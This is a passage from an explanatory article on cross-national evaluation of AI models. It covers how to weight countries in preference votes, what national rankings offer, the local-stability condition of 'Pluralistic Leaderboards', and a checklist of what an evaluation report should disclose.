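| France | 52% | 4% |
| Italy | 52% | 3% |
| Brazil | 49% | 11% |
| India | 46% | 65% |

A wins with an average of 50.8% if every country counts equally, but loses to B with 48.3% if every adult counts equally. Counting adults equally suits a claim about people's preferences, while counting countries equally suits a developer who wants a model that works in many markets. The evaluator should choose the weighting before seeing the votes.

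Separate national rankings avoid this choice and are more useful to someone choosing a model for one country. They should include win rates with margins of error, since ranks exaggerate small differences, and an estimate of how much ranks would shift by chance. But they can miss disagreement within countries, because national averages could look alike even if every country had the same large dissatisfied minority. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that the two main value dimensions in their survey accounted for no significant variation between the five countries on everyday prompts, although people within each country differed widely.

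Haghtalab and colleagues address this in "Pluralistic Leaderboards" with a condition called local stability. The top k models in a ranking are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to all k top models. A ranking meets the condition if this holds for every k.

In their example, 60% of users rank six models in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% have exactly the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry model ranks them A to F, as the majority does. The table checks how many users would prefer F to everything on the list:

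| List | Limit, 1/k | Users who prefer F to the whole list | Locally stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | Yes |
| A, B | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| A, B, C | 33% | 40% | No |
| A, B, C, D | 25% | 40% | No |

Moving F into third place fixes the ranking. Everyone then has their favorite model in the top three, and the majority's first two choices stay at the top.

The researchers also describe a second population with the same vote totals for every pair of models, in which every user's favorite is A, B or C. The Bradley–Terry ranking serves that population well. Because the totals match, an evaluator can tell the two populations apart only by collecting several votes from the same person. Evaluators who want this kind of ranking have to plan for repeated votes from the start.

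The method is not ready to replace a standard leaderboard. For rankings, its proven limit is about 64/k, where k is the number of models in the list, compared with 1/k for exact local stability. For lists of up to 64 models, that limit is at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In a simulation with 20 models, the method's rankings were locally stable at every length, while the standard ranking was not for the top four and top five when users within each cluster had similar tastes. But the researchers created the simulated users from Arena rankings for different types of prompt, so the test does not show how often real groups of people lose out.

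The method also assumes that each person's preferences are consistent, and it chooses each new pair based on earlier votes, so it can't simply be applied to an old dataset. It also protects only large groups. For a top-ten list, the limit is 10% of all users, so a country with 4% of users could dislike every model on the list without breaking the rule. National results are therefore still necessary.

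### What the report should disclose

- The target population, the countries and languages covered, and who could not take part, such as people without English or internet access.
- The panels used, and the number of people, comparisons and effective raters in each country.
- The source and year of every population figure, including any substitute for ethnicity or religion.
- The exact questions in every language and the results of any checks on their meaning.
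- Where the prompts came from, how the models produced the answers, and how often raters called a tie or rejected every answer.
- The weight given to each country in any overall average.
- Win rates with margins of error for each group, the noise baseline for rank shifts, and how far partial pooling moved each country's results.
- Any simulated votes, kept separate from the human ones.
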